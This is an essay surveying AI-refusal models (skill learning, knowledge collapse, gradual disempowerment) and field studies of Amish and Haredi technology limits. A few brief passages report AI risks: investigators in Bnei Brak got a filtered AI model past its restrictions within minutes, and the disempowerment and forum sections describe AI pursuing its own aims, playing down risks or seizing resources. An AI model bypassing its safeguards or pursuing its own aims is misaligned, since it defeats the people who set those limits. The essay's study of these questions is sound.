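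Substitution harms the group because the best learners teach the next generation. A group of complement users therefore gains about twice as much skill per generation as a group of substitute users. In 100 repetitions of the simulation, each population started with 10 per cent AI users. The population with substitute users led at first, but the one with complement users overtook it after 18 generations.

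The group's best strategy depends on how much variety it gives up for accuracy. Complement use is better for the group if the extra cut in spread from substitution, divided by the extra cut in error, exceeds α / [β(0.577 + ln N)], which is about 0.27 at the values above. In the example, this ratio is 0.45 / 0.30, or 1.5. A substitute that still halved the error would be better for the group only if it cut the spread by less than about 13 per cent.

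Zhong and colleagues' formula implies that complement use wins in more cases as the population grows, because the threshold falls, reaching about 0.14 with a million people. They write the opposite, that a larger population allows more use of substitutes because it can tolerate losing more variety. Skills that are hard to copy and allow little variation, such as advanced mathematics, raise the threshold and favour substitutes.

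### How strong a boundary has to be

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an advantage to the group can outweigh an advantage to the individual by dividing 1,000 simulated people into three groups. One began without AI, one with 10 per cent complement users and one with 10 per cent substitute users. People learnt skills only within their group but could copy a way of using AI from outside it. In an example run, they chose whom to copy from their own group 85 per cent of the time and from the whole population otherwise. Complement use gradually spread to all three groups. In the same simulation without group boundaries, substitute use took over.

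The 85 per cent figure is only a rough threshold. In 100 runs at different settings, complement use came to dominate only when people looked within their own group more than about 90 per cent of the time. The settings listed for these runs jump from 70 to 90 to 99 per cent, so the exact turning point is uncertain. With weaker boundaries, complement use sometimes rose by chance but later lost to substitution. A strong boundary gives a group time to benefit from its variety before its members copy the outsiders' shortcut.

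In the model, refusal looks less promising than limited use. People who use AI, whether as a complement or a substitute, do better on average than people without it, so abstainers tend to switch. Yet abstaining may be better for the group. In the settings given with the repeated runs, using AI as a complement cuts the error by 20 per cent and the spread by 50 per cent, and using it as a substitute cuts them by 30 and 75 per cent. If α, β and N keep the values used above, the best learner gains 2.74 per generation without AI, 1.07 with AI as a complement and 0.24 with AI as a substitute. A group that kept AI out would progress fastest, but it would have to stop its members from copying people who were visibly doing better.

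The model leaves out land ownership, livelihoods and armies. A group that falls behind learns from the others and never disappears, and a group that gets ahead cannot buy out its neighbours. The 18 generations are rounds of learning, which might take 18 years in total in a fast-moving trade or more than four centuries if parents teach children. Zhong and colleagues accept that the underlying model lacks strong empirical support, and note that AI could speed up each round so much that skills reach a very high level before progress stalls. Transformative AI might also prevent the stall by becoming the innovator that the next generation copies. The group would then keep improving without human variety, so protecting that variety would need a justification other than progress.

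### Models of knowledge collapse

Groups in that simulation slow down, whereas *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how a society could lose its shared knowledge altogether. The paper distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about her patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. If AI makes the diagnosis, she has less reason to work through it herself, and the profession loses her contribution. In the basic version of the model, AI advises on particular cases but adds nothing to general knowledge, and knowledge of a case is useless without the general knowledge to interpret it.

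The stock of general knowledge X changes from one period to the next according to

1/X_next = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ².

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who share what they learn, and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces. Σ² measures how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. If Σ² is 0.1, a stock of general knowledge of 5 stays at 5 when people's combined effort adds 5. If AI permanently reduced the addition to 2, the stock would settle at about 3.6. In the full model effort would fall further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying a particular case.

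Whether this decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people's effort responds to a change in its reward. With an elasticity of 4, a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4 per cent. If the elasticity is below 4, any positive stock of knowledge moves towards a stable level, which is lower when AI is more accurate. If it is above 4, a small stock shrinks to nothing.

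The threshold comes from how the stock behaves near zero. There, if the stock halves, the effort required to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, people's actual effort falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, their effort falls only to a half, so the stock recovers.

If effort is this elastic, the outcome also depends on AI's accuracy. Up to a critical accuracy, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point. Above that accuracy, every society loses its general knowledge, however much it had. The loss can be sudden, because the stable level of knowledge disappears while it is still well above zero. Welfare rises with accuracy at first and then falls, so the best accuracy for society lies below the critical one.

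The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, concludes that governments would need to suspend AI agents until public knowledge had recovered past the tipping point, and then cap the agents' accuracy permanently. This would be refusal of technology by law, and it would require a state to keep its citizens' tools worse than those available abroad.

Other models produce similarly worrying results under different assumptions. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* concerns copying, while *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models the capacity to adapt, which people maintain by exploring for themselves. If AI use exceeds a critical intensity, this capacity falls to zero wherever it starts. Below that intensity, it survives only if it starts above a minimum, so a temporary lapse could do permanent damage. A community that relied on AI for one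 generation might therefore not regain its old skills just by switching the AI off.

Checking the AI's answers may prevent some of the damage. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses a model based on Rogers' paradox, the finding that copying doesn't necessarily make a population better off, because copiers depend on others to find out what works. In the model, the paradox persists when people copy from AI, but disappears if they can override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer fails.

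### How well the knowledge models fit the world

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has estimated the elasticity the main result depends on. Four is high compared with estimates of how much working hours change with pay, which are usually below 1, though effort may respond more strongly when people can get the answer from a machine without effort. Elasticity probably also varies between fields. For example, compulsory medical training makes doctors study even if AI could diagnose their patients.

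The best evidence that AI reduces public contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi caution that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis. Programmers may also have used the time they saved to solve harder problems and publish the solutions. The model predicts a fall in questions, but the fall doesn't show that programmers collectively know less.

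The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is also doubtful, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that AI helps design proteins. They address this by extending the model. If AI generates some general knowledge but cannot fully replace human effort, some knowledge survives the collapse and the other results still hold. If AI can fully replace human effort, the argument no longer applies, and society might keep its knowledge while people lose the ability to use it without machines.

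Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes identical cohorts whose generations don't overlap and whose preferences don't differ. Robbins argues that including a grandmother would change the model's main results about stability. The objection is especially relevant to holdout groups, because grandparents who teach a trade out of duty make the community's learning less dependent on its rewards, which is the condition under which knowledge survives in the model.

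The models differ on whether a community should cut itself off. Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into "islands" that share general knowledge only among themselves, and find that larger islands can tolerate more accurate AI. For very large islands, the accuracy they can tolerate rises only with the logarithm of their size, while a small island may be unable to tolerate any AI. Zhong and colleagues find that boundaries protect careful users. A community could share knowledge widely and still protect its careful users by reading outsiders' medical journals while insisting that its own doctors make their own diagnoses. But a doctor who trains outside to understand those journals will probably also learn how her colleagues there use AI.

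Communities may have a separate reason not to share the same AI. According to *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), systems that learn from local or specialised data improve learning in every environment studied. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

### Gradual disempowerment

All these models assume that human effort still matters to the economy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence because their effort stops mattering, even if AI improves only gradually and no system tries to seize power. Their mostly verbal argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well largely because they needed people to function.

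In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms produce coffee and houses because people earn the money to buy them. If AI did most of the work, people would lose those earnings, and firms would produce for whoever still had money. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before machines can do everything, so a decade of rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

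The state would likewise depend less on its citizens' taxes and obedience, much as in the intelligence curse, and AI might draft laws so complicated that nobody could use them without AI. In a milder version, people remain comfortable but lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more art and reach more people than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In a harsher version, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford some necessities.

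Culture matters most for the argument that collapse requires nearly universal adoption of AI. In the past, a harmful custom or ideology could do only limited damage because it needed living people to pass it on. The communities it ruined lost out to others, and it declined with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this protection to weaken once AI can create and spread ideas. For example, a movement that persuaded its followers to have no children would once have died out with them, but AI systems could keep winning converts after they were gone, including among the children of people who abstain from AI.

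Kulveit and colleagues think the problems of a failing economy are more likely to spread to the state and its voters than to be corrected by them. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and the resulting laws and attitudes help them earn more. Attempts to protect people can also create new problems. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

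Refusing AI becomes harder each year. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to faster rivals, and a country that keeps humans in its army may fear defeat. People who avoid AI may find that they need it for friendships, entertainment and public services. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the legal system, which people can hardly use without a lawyer. They expect competitors to displace those who resist AI.

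### Who would lose power, and whether people would fight

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that this process would disempower most people but not everyone. Wages might vanish, but somebody would still own the companies and data centres and receive their profits. Even if AI systems earned money, competition could drive their pay down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would be few enough to agree on how to avoid it.

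This objection assumes that developers have solved alignment. The post's author thinks that the disempowerment of all humans would then be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If the objection is right, gradual disempowerment would slowly lead to rule by a small group. A holdout group's survival would then depend on a few human owners, but this might still be an improvement, since they might choose to spare a community that would not survive impersonal competition.

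The same post also describes a scenario in which the process could continue. About 20 leading companies and several rival blocs compete, and people who let AI pursue its own aims gain an advantage over people who don't. Those who gain the advantage adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing and come to prefer AI that plays down the risks. More cautious people start fewer AI companies and use AI less, so they control a shrinking share of the economy. This is a version of the displacement that Kulveit and colleagues predict, and it depends on competition staying strong enough to keep the leaders from cooperating.

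Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that society would drift towards such an outcome without resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. They may even act before the technology arrives. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who believe that AI will soon replace them might strike or riot before it can. Jedlička calls an upheaval caused by the expectation of superhuman AI a "social singularity".

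He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, and accepts that some developments may reverse. This would make it less likely that everyone took the same path, and a country that held back could take in people who wanted to live without AI. Unrest could hurt holdout groups too. If a mob attacked data centres, governments might pass emergency laws against anyone who opposed AI, including peaceful farmers.

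Kulveit and colleagues consider protest, but fear that AI surveillance could stop it early. Much therefore depends on timing, because a general strike can force a government to negotiate only while the country still needs its workers. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but they don't show that the opponents of AI would win.

### What would let a holdout group last

Isolation protects a group's habits, and AI could make isolation harder or easier. Suppose AI does what people ask, power remains dispersed and everyone receives enough money to live on. Outsiders could then use AI to tailor entertainment and propaganda to each member of a traditional community. But the community could also use AI to defend itself. A homeschooling church could have AI write novels and teach mathematics in keeping with its beliefs, and check every message its children received. Young people would give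 up less by staying, since nobody would need outside qualifications to earn a living. If medicine greatly extended human life, today's elders could still be enforcing their rules in the year 3000.

Monitoring of this kind could turn a shrinking group into a growing one. A group with 1.2 daughters per woman would shrink slowly if 80 per cent of them stayed, but grow by 14 per cent per generation if 95 per cent did. But such an enclave would still be using AI, within limits, and would depend on whoever supplied it. A community that refused AI altogether would face the same persuasion without these defences. Children in a fully monitored enclave would also have little chance to compare ways of life, so the refusal would be a deliberate choice only for their elders.

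Rising land taxes are a more ordinary problem. If the surrounding economy and the price of land grew by 20 per cent a year while a farming community's income grew by 2 per cent, a land tax that takes 5 per cent of that income today would take all of it after about 18 years. The growth rates are invented, but any lasting gap of this kind would eventually have the same effect. The community might avoid it by owning shares in AI companies and paying the tax from the profits, if its beliefs allowed that. Some members would then have to deal with the outside economy, and the community would need courts that protected small shareholders.

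A law could solve the tax problem by exempting the land and forbidding its sale to outsiders, but only as long as somebody enforces it. Voters and taxpayers now have at least some influence over courts and police, but Kulveit and colleagues expect this influence to weaken. A holdout group would do best to secure its rights early, while the state still needs people, and to have them written into a constitution that is hard to amend. Even then, a ruler with an obedient robot army could ignore the constitution.

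The group would then depend on the goodwill of the powerful. In a very rich economy, rulers might readily let the group keep a few valleys, which would be a tiny part of everything they owned. Rulers competing with each other might be less willing, since one who left the valleys to farmers could fall behind a rival who covered similar land with power plants. So a holdout group's chances depend partly on whether the powerful have settled their own rivalry.

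*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a post on an online forum, proposes protection on a far larger scale. It asks anyone who starts "fooming" (slang for an AI's rapid improvement of itself) to make sure that every living person can choose to move to a region without AGI, such as a separate galaxy. Settlers would wake on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Nothing outside the region could affect them, and they probably couldn't observe anything outside it. Nobody would intervene, even if they set up a fascist government or were about to kill themselves with engineered diseases. In other versions, the ban on AGI lasts only 100 or 1,000 years, or each person is copied so that one copy can leave and the other stay.

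The author estimates that there are roughly ten reachable galaxies for every person alive, so one galaxy for all the settlers to share would be a modest request. The author nevertheless puts the chance of a future that gives each person such a share at below 1 per cent, mainly because AI companies seem likely to create systems that disempower humanity. The proposal is mostly a test of people's confidence, since anyone who thinks it is safe to let an AI improve itself should also be prepared to trust it to keep this promise over trillions of years.

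An AI would enforce the ban, and it would probably have to remain more capable than the settlers forever. It would also have to decide what counts as AGI, for instance when someone's brain implants began to do more of the thinking than their brain. One objection is that the enforcing AI might develop other interests and take most of the galaxy's resources. The author replies that people who fear this should not trust a self-improving AI in the first place. A protected region on Earth would require the same trust but would lack the settlers' distance from other groups, so engineered diseases could cross its borders and its neighbours might one day want the land.

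## Field studies of the Amish, the Haredim and other people who limit technology

In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, careful users of AI lasted only if people took their habits from their own group more than about 90 per cent of the time. The Amish and the Haredim keep roughly this kind of boundary. Decades of research on both groups show how limits on technology work in daily life and how people get around them.

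The Amish descend from Swiss and German Anabaptists, Christians who baptise only people old enough to choose, and became a separate group in 1693. The Haredim live mainly in Israel and the north-eastern United States. Both groups formed to pass on a religious way of life rather than to oppose machines, and they restrict a technology when their leaders think it gets in the way.

### How an Amish church decides

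An Amish church district is a congregation of about 20 to 40 households that worship in one another's homes. Its leaders are a bishop, a few ministers and a deacon, all chosen by lot from the ordinary members. The district's rules, the Ordnung, are mostly unwritten and cover everything from hat brims to engines. Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt explain in *The Amish* (2013), the standard study, that members meet twice a year before communion to say whether they still agree with the rules. If they are badly divided, the district may postpone communion, so a bishop who wants to ban something has to persuade members first.

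*Lessons of Amish Hackers* (Kelly, 2010) describes how the process often begins when an Amish man who wants a new device asks his bishop for permission to try it. The bishop may agree on condition that the man gives it up if it harms him or others. Family, neighbours and ministers then watch the effects. They might notice, for example, that a man with a new machine no longer asks his neighbours to help with the harvest. The church can accept the device, limit it or ban it, and can reverse its decision years later.

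Many of the limits look odd until their purpose is clear. Kelly found that some churches allow tractors only with steel wheels, so that nobody can use one as a car. Others allow a diesel engine to power a threshing machine but not to move it, so horses pull the machine and engine across the field. Some require open buggies, which give teenagers no private place to sit. A few allow cars if the owner paints them entirely black.

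Kraybill told Michigan Public (2013) that such rules have a religious reason, since people who see themselves as pilgrims on the way to heaven do not want to become too involved in this world. Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society, pointed out in a 2007 article that the rules also keep the group together by making its members visibly different. A buggy slows its driver down, but it also shows everyone on the road that he is Amish. A church therefore has a reason to keep a rule even when the banned device would do little damage. A technology nobody can see, such as a chatbot on an office computer, is harder to govern in the same way.

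The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* takes the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, where it means the choices a culture makes about which technologies to live with. Every culture makes such choices, but the Amish do so consciously.

### The telephone

Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early 1900s. Around 1910 their church leaders told them to remove the phones. *The Riddle of Amish Culture*, Kraybill's history of the settlement, reports that the reasons included gossip over shared lines and a wish to keep the outside world out of the house. In the 1930s several families asked for a shared phone to call a doctor or the fire brigade. The church agreed, provided that the phone stayed outside the home.

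The usual solution became a small shed by a lane, with one telephone for several households. A farmer can call the vet from it, but incoming calls don't interrupt his meals at home. Workshops later got phones of their own. The sheds are still in use, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) photographed a solar-powered one near Ephrata, Pennsylvania, in September 2025.

Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes an Amish settlement where about 100 building crews left for work every day and needed to make calls on the road. Many members had already bought mobile phones. Several ministers wanted them to stop using the phones because they feared that private text messages would help people have affairs and that smartphones would bring in pornography.

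The settlement's answer was the "black-box phone", an ordinary landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network. It draws power from a car's cigarette lighter, and Ems saw one mounted in a plywood box. The crew shares the phone, which can't send texts or reach the internet. It is a nuisance to carry, and the others can hear every conversation. The ministers hoped that nobody would need his own phone if the crew had this one.

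Ems repeatedly met Amish people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it. One of her closest contacts, a minister she calls Noah, had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She does not regard this as hypocrisy, because members discuss such cases with their families and ministers and settle on uses that fit their work. Her interpretation may be too generous, because the roughly 30 Amish leaders she interviewed had some reason to present their churches as orderly, and this kind of study cannot show how many members simply ignored the rule. Still, the people around them expected even rule-breakers to explain their phone use, and most smartphone owners face no such expectation.

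Some Anabaptists also limit what their computers can do. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite, whose church is related to the Amish, began selling the Classic Word Processor in 2005. It handles letters, spreadsheets and invoices but has no internet connection, sound, photographs or games. Hoover told The Philadelphia Inquirer that 21 years in this business had not made him popular, since people disagree about whether his machines do too much or too little. A furniture maker in Ems's study used a service that turned customers' emails into faxes.

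The pressure to adopt technology comes mainly from business. Amish people have been taking up technology faster as more of them run firms instead of farms, according to Michigan Public. Farmland is expensive, and a man who builds kitchens for outsiders has to deal with their emails and deadlines. A delicatessen owner in the report kept his accounts with paper and pencil but said he would love to have accounting software.

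### How fast the Amish grow, and who stays

North America had about 5,000 Amish people in 1900. By June 2026 it had 421,200, according to the *Amish Population Profile 2026* from the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania. On average, the population doubled in just under 20 years. Families have five or more children on average, at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults, and hardly anyone joins from outside.

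Recent growth has been a little slower. The population rose by 32 per cent between 2017 and 2026, a rate that would double it in about 22 years. In the last of those years it rose by about 10,245, or 2.5 per cent, which would double it in 28 years. The totals are estimates based on almanacs, newsletters and local informants, so a single year's growth is weak evidence of a trend. Both rates are slower than the 20-year doubling that writers who expect such groups to eventually outnumber everyone else tend to project centuries ahead.

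The growth is spread over 3,285 districts with an average of about 128 people each. In the past year the Amish founded 43 settlements and gave up none. Most start very small. The Young Center's *Amish Population in the United States by State and County, 2026* (2026) lists about 20 people at Clanton, Alabama, founded in 2025, and 2,155 at Dover, Delaware, founded in 1915. Families move for cheaper land, rural isolation or suitable work, and sometimes to end a quarrel in the church. Moving lets people who disagree about a rule live by different ones without either side leaving the Amish.

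The 85 per cent figure is an average across churches that differ widely. In *An Amish Paradox* (2010), Charles Hurst and David McConnell found that the stricter churches of Holmes County, Ohio, kept more of their children. The conservative Andy Weaver churches kept well over 90 per cent, and the more liberal New Order churches about 60 per cent. With five children per family and 25-year generations, a group that kept 95 per cent of its children would double every 20 years, and one that kept 60 per cent would double every 43.

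Strict rules probably help keep children in the church, because a young man who has never driven a car or used a computer has fewer ways to earn a living elsewhere. But other differences between the churches, including how they treat people who leave, could also explain why stricter churches keep more of their children. Someone who leaves a New Order church may also join a car-driving Amish or Mennonite church a few miles away and keep most of the old beliefs. The Young Center excludes car-driving groups from its count, so such a move counts as a loss.

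A high retention rate does not prove that everyone who stays is content. Ems notes that Amish children get little formal schooling, that the churches enforce strict roles for men and women, and that shunning can devastate people the church has expelled. Before baptism, young people choose whether to stay, usually knowing that nearly everyone they love will remain. Their reasons for staying do not affect the group's survival, but they matter to anyone who wants to recommend the Amish as an example.

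### What the Amish depend on

The building crews in the settlement Ems studied worked for customers outside it. So did the furniture maker, whose business was at risk because his contacts had moved their orders online. Amish families also hire drivers with vans and sell to tourists. Most of them earn their money from the surrounding economy, though they have kept their distance from it in what they own and how they live.

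The Amish also use outside hospitals. Most avoid commercial health insurance and pay large medical bills through church funds. In Lancaster County, the Clinic for Special Children has treated inherited diseases among Amish and Mennonite children since 1989, using genetic testing that the Amish could not provide themselves. If its doctors started using AI to interpret the tests, the children would benefit from a technology their parents had never adopted.

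The attack on an Amish school at Nickel Mines, Pennsylvania, in October 2006 showed how much a pacifist community relies on outside police. A gunman took the girls hostage and shot ten, killing five. The teacher had run to a nearby farm for help, and state police arrived within minutes of an emergency call. Helicopters took the wounded to hospital. The community forgave the killer and comforted his family, but it had no means of its own to stop him or to save the girls who survived.

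American law also exempts the Amish from some obligations. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists the military draft, school attendance up to the age of 16 and Social Security, the federal pension scheme. When the United States had a draft, however, Amish men who refused to fight usually had to do civilian service instead. The Social Security exemption covers only the self-employed and, since 1988, Amish employees of Amish employers. The Amish pay income and property taxes, including taxes for state schools that most of their children do not attend.

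The Amish won exemptions from Social Security and from compulsory high school after open conflict with the government. In 1961 federal tax officers seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who would not pay into Social Security, and the publicity helped persuade Congress to change the law four years later. Wisconsin fined Amish parents five dollars each for taking their children out of school after the eighth grade, when they are about 14. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school beyond that grade.

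Both exemptions have conditions that would exclude a new holdout group. The Social Security exemption is open only to members of religious sects that have existed continuously since the end of 1950 and look after their own dependants. In *Yoder*, the Court relied on the long history of the Amish and said that a way of life based on purely secular beliefs, such as Henry David Thoreau's at Walden Pond, would not qualify. A village founded in 2027 by people who wanted, for secular reasons, to raise their children without AI would not qualify either.

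Even the Amish cannot count on local officials to accommodate them. CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* describes a 2026 dispute in Mille Lacs County, Minnesota. During the Covid pandemic, the county replaced its paper building permit application with an online form. Members of two Amish congregations could not use it, and many built houses without a permit. The county later brought back a paper form but charged an extra $50 for it. A court convicted one man who had lived in his house for about five years, and he went straight to jail.

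This account comes from the congregations' lawyer at First Liberty, a firm that takes religious freedom cases. The county declined to discuss ongoing cases, and it may have had safety concerns that the lawyer left out. The form could cause trouble even if nobody in the county office disliked the Amish. Once officials assumed that every applicant was online, a family without the internet had no lawful way to apply. If public offices start to deal with people mainly through AI assistants, the same could happen with tax returns, medical appointments and school places.

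### ChatGPT in Holmes County

Erik German (2026) visited the Wengerds, a large Old Order family in Holmes County, for his New York Magazine report *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, had used ChatGPT to help write his wife a Valentine's note, and she guessed at once that the eloquence was not his. His church bans smartphones and social media but had plainly not banned chatbots. It also allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and a filtered version of the internet.

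Ian Wengerd, Daniel's cousin, runs a metal-fabrication firm with about 30 employees that does government and private work. Futurism's summary of the magazine's report quotes him as saying he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Amish users in the county use AI at work through Christian filtering services, mostly to draft emails and contracts or make spreadsheets. John Wengerd, 19, said he could not lie in bed asking a chatbot questions because he had no access to one at home, where he rides horses and feeds chickens.

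Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells how his brother Lewis, who had no computer to hand, called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone to research an excavating machine for his employer. Lewis's church had allowed simple phones because they could do so little, but his could now reach one of the most capable technologies in the world without any change to the phone or the rule.

The Wengerds are unusual. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimated that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of around 40,000 people, that is fewer than 2,000, or under 5 per cent. These figures rest on one informed man's guesses and may miss teenagers with hidden smartphones or people who only use the telephone number. A reader of Amish America who said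 she was Amish commented that she had never heard of it.

German looked for Amish people who use AI, so the report can't show how common such use is. It is good evidence that an Old Order church can allow AI in its members' offices while keeping it out of their homes. It is too early to know whether that separation will last, because the telephone took decades to move from the lane to the workshop, and ChatGPT had been available for less than four years when the report appeared.

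### The Haredi bans

Haredi rabbis have tried to stop AI by decree. They opposed the internet earlier, and in May 2012 about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn it. According to Louis Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, the leaders originally wanted a total ban but soon realised they could not get one and settled for filters. Makers of "kosher" phones, which block or lack a web browser, did good business as a result.

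Internet use among Haredim in Israel grew anyway, from 28 per cent in 2008 to 42 per cent in 2015. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The 2025 Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox Society* (2025) put the figure at 69 per cent. Many now earn their living online. Keene explains that e-commerce suits them because women can work from home and men can deal with customers anonymously. The Haredim have moved from refusing the internet to limited use of it, much as the Amish did with the telephone, but more quickly.

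JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence* reports that more than a dozen Skver rabbis prohibited AI altogether soon after ChatGPT appeared. (Skver, Gur and Satmar are Hasidic movements, each with its own hereditary leader, or rebbe.) Another set of Hasidic guidelines, described by Israel National News, set different rules by age. Teenagers could not use AI even with a parent beside them, though the parent could ask the question and pass on a checked answer. Young women studying for a profession could use it under supervision.

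On 4 January 2026 Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel brought senior rabbis together in Lakewood, New Jersey, a centre of Haredi life. According to Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction*, the immediate cause was the rabbis' discovery that people could call AI services from phones without internet access. In Israel a rabbinical committee can block unsuitable numbers on kosher phones, but the United States has no such system.

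The meeting resolved to hold a day of prayer and fasting and to promote phones that block AI. The Yeshiva World's *Gedolei Yisroel Convene Emergency Gathering to Address Dangers of AI* reports that schools were to tell pupils about the dangers that day. Those present feared addiction and false relationships with machines, especially among the young. They also objected on religious grounds that studying Torah requires toil (*ameilut* in Hebrew), and that someone who has a chatbot write a commentary for the Sabbath meal skips the part that makes it holy. A second meeting followed on the Thursday, according to The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva*, but the rabbis had still not set a date for the fast.

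The Gur movement went further in February, when its rabbis forbade any dialogue with AI, even for work or with a company's automated customer service, Israel National News reports. They allowed supervised use of some tools that only produce an output, such as a picture. They objected to conversation because people had found in AI an "available and convenient friend". This rule is more exact than a ban on a device, and resembles the Amish rule that allows an engine to be used for threshing but not for driving.

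In late May the Satmar Rebbe told his followers to keep away from any device that gives access to AI. Tikvah (2026) identifies him as Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group. In the address, reported by Israel National News, he said that families used to be able to keep a dangerous device out of the house, but AI could be reached on every phone. He therefore ordered people to report anyone they knew who used it. If neighbours can't see whether someone is breaking a rule, leaders need informers or a working filter to enforce it.

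Filters do not work very well yet. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Lir Spiriton, 2026) describes a test at a computer centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city near Tel Aviv. The investigators posed as religious students on a computer with the strictest filtering. Within minutes they got the AI model to bypass its restrictions. It explained the harm that conversion therapy can do to gay people, discussed theologies without a supreme being, and gave contact details for joining the army, which most Haredi leaders oppose.

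Spiriton also spoke to David, a 32-year-old from a very conservative community, who said that everyone there consults ChatGPT. Some of his friends had removed their strict filters because these made AI useless for work. If that is common, a strict filter can leave people with less protection than a looser one would have. Malki, a 21-year-old woman who had left her Hasidic community about a year earlier, said that AI had helped her imagine a life outside it. She had been too frightened to contact the organisations that help people leave, but she could ask AI in private. Her story doesn't establish a trend, and people left before there were chatbots, but it does show why rabbis might fear AI more than television.

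Many Haredim never accepted the bans. Some joked about the first "AI-generated fast". A reader of The Yeshiva World called AI a huge danger but also crucial for business, and asked whether the yeshivas (religious colleges) would turn down donations from people who made their money with it. The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* quotes a woman on an Orthodox forum who wondered whether she was a horrible person for using AI against rabbinic advice when it kept her life in order. The Orthodox Union, a large American organisation outside the Haredi world, is building its own AI tools for studying Torah.

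Rabbi Gil Student (2026) thinks that bans work for some communities and that others, including his own, have to teach children to use AI without letting it replace their own thinking. This is sensible advice, but it requires more of each person than a ban does. However, Keene told The Nation that even the strictest rule is useless if nobody follows it.

### Secular refusal and how far AI has spread

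People without a church or a rebbe find it harder to refuse technology as a group. The Russian news site Lenta.ru surveyed several attempts. The Luddite Club began with a few dozen teenagers in Brooklyn who swapped their smartphones for flip phones and met in a park on Sundays to read and draw. The Offline Club, which started in Amsterdam, charges about €7 to €8 for an evening without phones. It claims tens of thousands of participants, but nobody has audited the figure. Settlements such as Dancing Rabbit, an ecovillage in Missouri, go further by sharing resources and sometimes limiting the internet to common rooms, though few ban it.

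Living without a smartphone takes extra time, because it is hard to use electronic tickets, bank logins and the parents' chat at school with a flip phone. An Amish person meets the same obstacles but shares them with neighbours, who have a phone shed and their own school. Members of the Offline Club pick up their phones at the door when they leave and go home to a city where everyone is expected to have one. Groups like the Offline Club are too new to have a retention rate, and most are not trying to raise children in a separate way of life.

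The two largest school districts in the United States, New York and Los Angeles, have imposed moratoriums on AI (Chris Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, September 2026). Los Angeles bars students from using generative AI for the current school year (Syracuse University, *Jing Lei Discusses AI Ban with Los Angeles Times*, 2026). New York promised to review all technology tools in its schools and bar any that are not essential to learning (City of New York, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). These limits cover far more children than there are among the Amish, but they may not last. New York's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and dropped the ban about four months later.

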